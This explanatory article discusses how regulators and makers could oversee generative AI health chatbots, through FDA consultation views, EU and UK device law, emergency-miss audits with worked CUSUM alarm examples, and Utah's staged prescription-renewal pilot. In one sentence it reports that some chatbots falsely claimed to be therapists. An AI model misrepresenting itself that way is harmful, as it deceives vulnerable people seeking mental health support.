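Whether monitoring after release can safely replace some testing beforehand depends on how quickly it detects a problem and how many people use the product in the meantime. A small hospital tool might harm nobody before its maker corrects it. With a popular chatbot, even a month's delay would expose millions of people, so the maker should have to establish how often it misses emergencies before releasing it. Monitoring is better suited to rare errors, because no test of practical size could establish how often they occur.

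Any formal policy may be far off. Covington notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but didn't issue the main guidance until years later.

### What doctors, industry and patients want

The consultation closed on 19 October and drew more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The groups agree more on the need for oversight than on whom it should cover or who should carry it out.

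Organisations of doctors and other care providers want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices. They argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). This is persuasive for faults in a model, which a family doctor cannot test for. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, also holds makers responsible for keeping their products working well, but told MedTech Dive that healthcare institutions should vet AI tools and use them responsibly. When people use a chatbot at home, no doctor is involved and only the maker can monitor it.

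In a press release, the American Medical Association also supports risk-based oversight. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that the American College of Radiology took a firmer position in an earlier consultation and wanted the FDA to update its authorisation routes for generative AI. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, thought the agency's existing powers were sufficient.

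The American Hospital Association has some sympathy with the exchange that Innolitics wants. In comments on an earlier consultation, it suggested that makers who submit detailed monitoring plans could get through clearance more easily. According to 24x7 Magazine, the association is concerned that the current structure slows adoption and raises costs, because AI systems evolve and take on new uses.

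The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which represents businesses, supports the two axes but wants objective criteria and worked examples for placing a product on them. Without these, it argues, two makers could describe similar products differently and face different requirements. It also warns that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design products around the categories instead of reducing risk. It prefers tests of specific tasks to general claims of "competency", a term that might suggest software has human-like abilities.

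The Chamber objects to treating software as riskier merely because patients use it. In its view, risk depends on how an answer leads to action, including how urgent the problem is and whether a qualified person checks the answer first. This test is sensible, but chatbots can still be high-risk under it, because someone who asks at midnight whether chest pain can wait has an urgent problem and nobody to check the answer.

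Patient advocates are more concerned about products that the paper leaves out. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants greater oversight of chatbots and AI companions whether or not companies market them for health (MedTech Dive). Experts told an FDA committee in 2025 that people were turning to unregulated chatbots for mental health support and that some chatbots falsely claimed to be therapists. A rule that covered only chatbots marketed for health would miss many such cases. But a rule for every chatbot that can discuss health would cover nearly all chatbots, and might lead companies to block health questions. Regulators could avoid both problems by applying requirements to any product above a certain number of health conversations, and limiting those requirements at first to emergencies and medicines.

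### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Whether EU device law applies to software also depends on the purpose its maker declares in labels, instructions and advertising. If that purpose is medical, the software's class depends on the harm a wrong decision could cause. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa, which requires assessment by an outside body. It is in class IIb if a decision based on it could cause serious deterioration, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. An authorised triage chatbot could therefore be placed in class III, while a general-purpose model with no medical claims falls outside these classes.

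The EU's AI Act adds duties for makers of high-risk systems, which include AI in medical devices that need outside assessment and systems intended to triage patients in emergency care. Makers must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, state what it is and monitor the system after release. The Act sets no required accuracy figure for medical advice. An amendment in force since July 2026 has postponed these duties to December 2027 for listed uses such as emergency triage, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Existing device law still applies.

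The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) took a similar position on language models in 2023. It said a general-purpose model was unlikely to be a medical device if no medical claims were made for it, but a model developed or adapted for a medical purpose was likely to be one. Stricter duties to monitor devices after release have applied in Great Britain since June 2025. The MHRA's AI Airlock programme has let manufacturers and regulators try out ways of testing AI devices. In September 2025, the agency also set up a national commission to recommend new rules for AI in healthcare.

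### Finding the emergencies to audit

A maker can monitor its chatbot even if the law doesn't require it. The simplest method is to have clinicians read a random sample of health conversations each month. This can uncover problems that nobody thought to test for, and it shows whether users have begun asking different kinds of questions. But if 1% of conversations are emergencies, clinicians would have to read about 20,000 conversations to find 200 emergencies.

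Software can search for likely emergencies instead, but this can make the measured miss rate too low. Suppose that System A handles 1,000 emergencies and misses 50. If the search finds 90% of those that System A recognised but only half of those that it missed, the audit will contain 855 recognised emergencies and 25 missed ones. The measured miss rate will be 2.8% instead of 5%. This error is likely if the maker searches with the same model, because a description too vague for the chatbot to recognise as an emergency may also be too vague for the search.

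Makers should therefore use a different method for the search and have clinicians read a random sample of the conversations it did not select. They could also ask consenting users a few days later whether they went to hospital. People who died or became seriously ill would be less likely to reply, so follow-up cannot replace the audit.

The FDA also asks whether AI "supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring. These agents could read far more conversations than clinicians can, but Hall Render notes that the FDA recognises someone would have to evaluate the agents too.

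### Why a monthly alarm can be too slow

Suppose that a regulator sets a 5% limit on missed emergencies and the maker audits 200 emergencies a month. At exactly 5%, the audit should find 10 misses on average. The number varies by chance, with a standard deviation of

√(200 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 3.1

A common rule in industrial quality control is to raise an alarm when a result is more than three standard deviations above the expected value. Here the threshold is 10 + 9.2 = 19.2, so 20 misses would raise an alarm. If the true rate stays at 5%, the rule produces a false alarm only about once every 31 years.

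The alarm is also slow to detect real problems. If a new model raises the miss rate to 8%, the monthly audit will find 16 misses on average, and the chance of finding the 20 or more needed to trigger the alarm is only 18% in a given month. The alarm would take 5.6 months on average to go off.

A cumulative count is quicker because it remembers earlier months. One version, known as a CUSUM chart, compares each month's misses with 13, halfway between the 10 expected at 5% and the 16 expected at 8%:

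new score = previous score + misses this month − 13

If the result is negative, the score returns to zero, so a long run of good months cannot offset a later decline. The alarm sounds when the score reaches 9. The table shows an invented series of results after a model update.

| Month after the update | Missed emergencies out of 200 | Score | Monthly alarm at 20 | Cumulative alarm at 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
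| 1 | 15 | 2 | No | No |
| 2 | 17 | 6 | No | No |
| 3 | 14 | 7 | No | No |
| 4 | 18 | 12 | No | Yes |

No single month reaches 20, but four slightly bad months in a row are unlikely to be chance. If the true rate is 8%, the cumulative alarm goes off after about 3.6 months on average, two months sooner than the monthly alarm. It also gives slightly fewer false alarms, about one every 40 years.

If 1% of a million daily conversations involve an emergency, a rise in the miss rate from 5% to 8% means 300 more missed emergencies a day, or about 18,000 over those two months. If 40% of these people delay care and the delay harms 10% of those who do, the slower alarm results in about 700 more injuries.

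Even 3.6 months is too long for a product of that size, and its maker can afford a larger audit. If the audit covered 800 emergencies in the first month after an update, the three-standard-deviation alarm would trigger at 59 misses and have about a 76% chance of detecting the rise in that month alone. It makes sense to concentrate auditing after each update, when a sudden change is most likely, and to use the cumulative count to detect gradual changes between updates.

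Setting the alarm threshold also means weighing unnecessary investigations by the maker against missed problems that can injure hundreds of people. One false alarm every few years would be acceptable in exchange for earlier detection, so a regulator could set the threshold lower than is usual in industrial practice. For errors with no offsetting benefit, such as recommending a lethal dose, a single confirmed case should trigger an investigation.

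### Retesting new models and agreeing on changes in advance

Before releasing a new version, the maker should give it the same emergency test as the last one, including some secret cases, and check that it meets the original limit. This can reveal a fault before it triggers an alarm. The FDA is considering using the first assessment as a baseline for later versions in a similar way. The maker should also retest after changing the instructions or safety filters, even if the model stays the same, because a new instruction to avoid alarming users could by itself raise the share of emergencies the chatbot misses.

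The maker of a symptom checker built on another company's model may not know when the supplier has updated it. Innolitics proposed in 2024 that makers rerun a standard test every night to detect such changes. A contract that requires notice and lets the maker keep the old version for a while would be safer, since a nightly test can only detect a problem after the new model has begun answering patients. The FDA has also suggested that model developers could voluntarily give it confidential information about their models, including how they notify customers of updates. Filing this information would not authorise the model for any medical use.

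For authorised devices, the FDA can approve a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how the company will test them. The company can then make those changes without a new application. These plans work well when a company knows what it will change, but Hall Render points out that changes to generative AI are difficult to specify in advance.

One solution would be for the plan to specify the tests a new model must pass instead of the changes a developer may make. The plan could allow any new model that, in testing, misses no more than 5% of emergencies, stays within a set rate of needless referrals and makes no lethal dosing errors. It could also require the developer to release the model to a small share of users first, and to return to the old model if the cumulative alarm goes off. A change in what the product does, such as starting to renew prescriptions,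 would still need a new application.

### Staged release in Utah

Utah can temporarily waive some of its rules for companies testing AI, and in January 2026 it announced an agreement that allows Doctronic's AI system to renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions without a doctor's approval. The agreement covers about 190 common medicines and excludes opioid painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. Doctors must review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system can handle that class by itself.

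Renewing a prescription is a much narrower decision than advising on a new symptom. A doctor has already chosen the drug, so the system only has to decide whether continuing it is still safe. If it is unsure, it can refer the patient to a doctor with little risk, provided the patient has enough tablets to last until the appointment. However, the system would be at the far end of the FDA's first axis once the reviews are over, because it acts instead of advising.

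Reviewing each drug class separately is sensible because a system that handles blood pressure drugs well may miss a dangerous interaction with a blood thinner. It also protects the first patients, since a doctor can stop a bad renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, while an audit of past conversations can only find the error afterwards.

The limit of 250 is less reassuring for rare errors, because even if doctors found no severe errors among 250 independent renewals, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, or 1,200 per 100,000. Doctronic reported before the pilot that its system's treatment plans had matched doctors' in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. This is evidence of general ability, but urgent care cases differ from renewals, and the system and the doctor could both be wrong when they agree. Utah's most informative result would be how many renewals the reviewing doctors overturned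 in each class, and how many of those could have caused severe harm.

The FDA's TEMPO pilot lets selected companies collect data from real patients without the authorisation usually required before sale. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent (MedTech Dive).

The maker of a general-purpose chatbot could apply the same principle without having doctors approve every reply. It could release a new model to 1% of users, have clinicians audit the model's replies in several hundred emergencies, including enough of each important kind, and expand the release only if the results meet the limit. It would need to repeat this for each new model, because 250 good decisions by one version are little evidence of how its replacement will perform.
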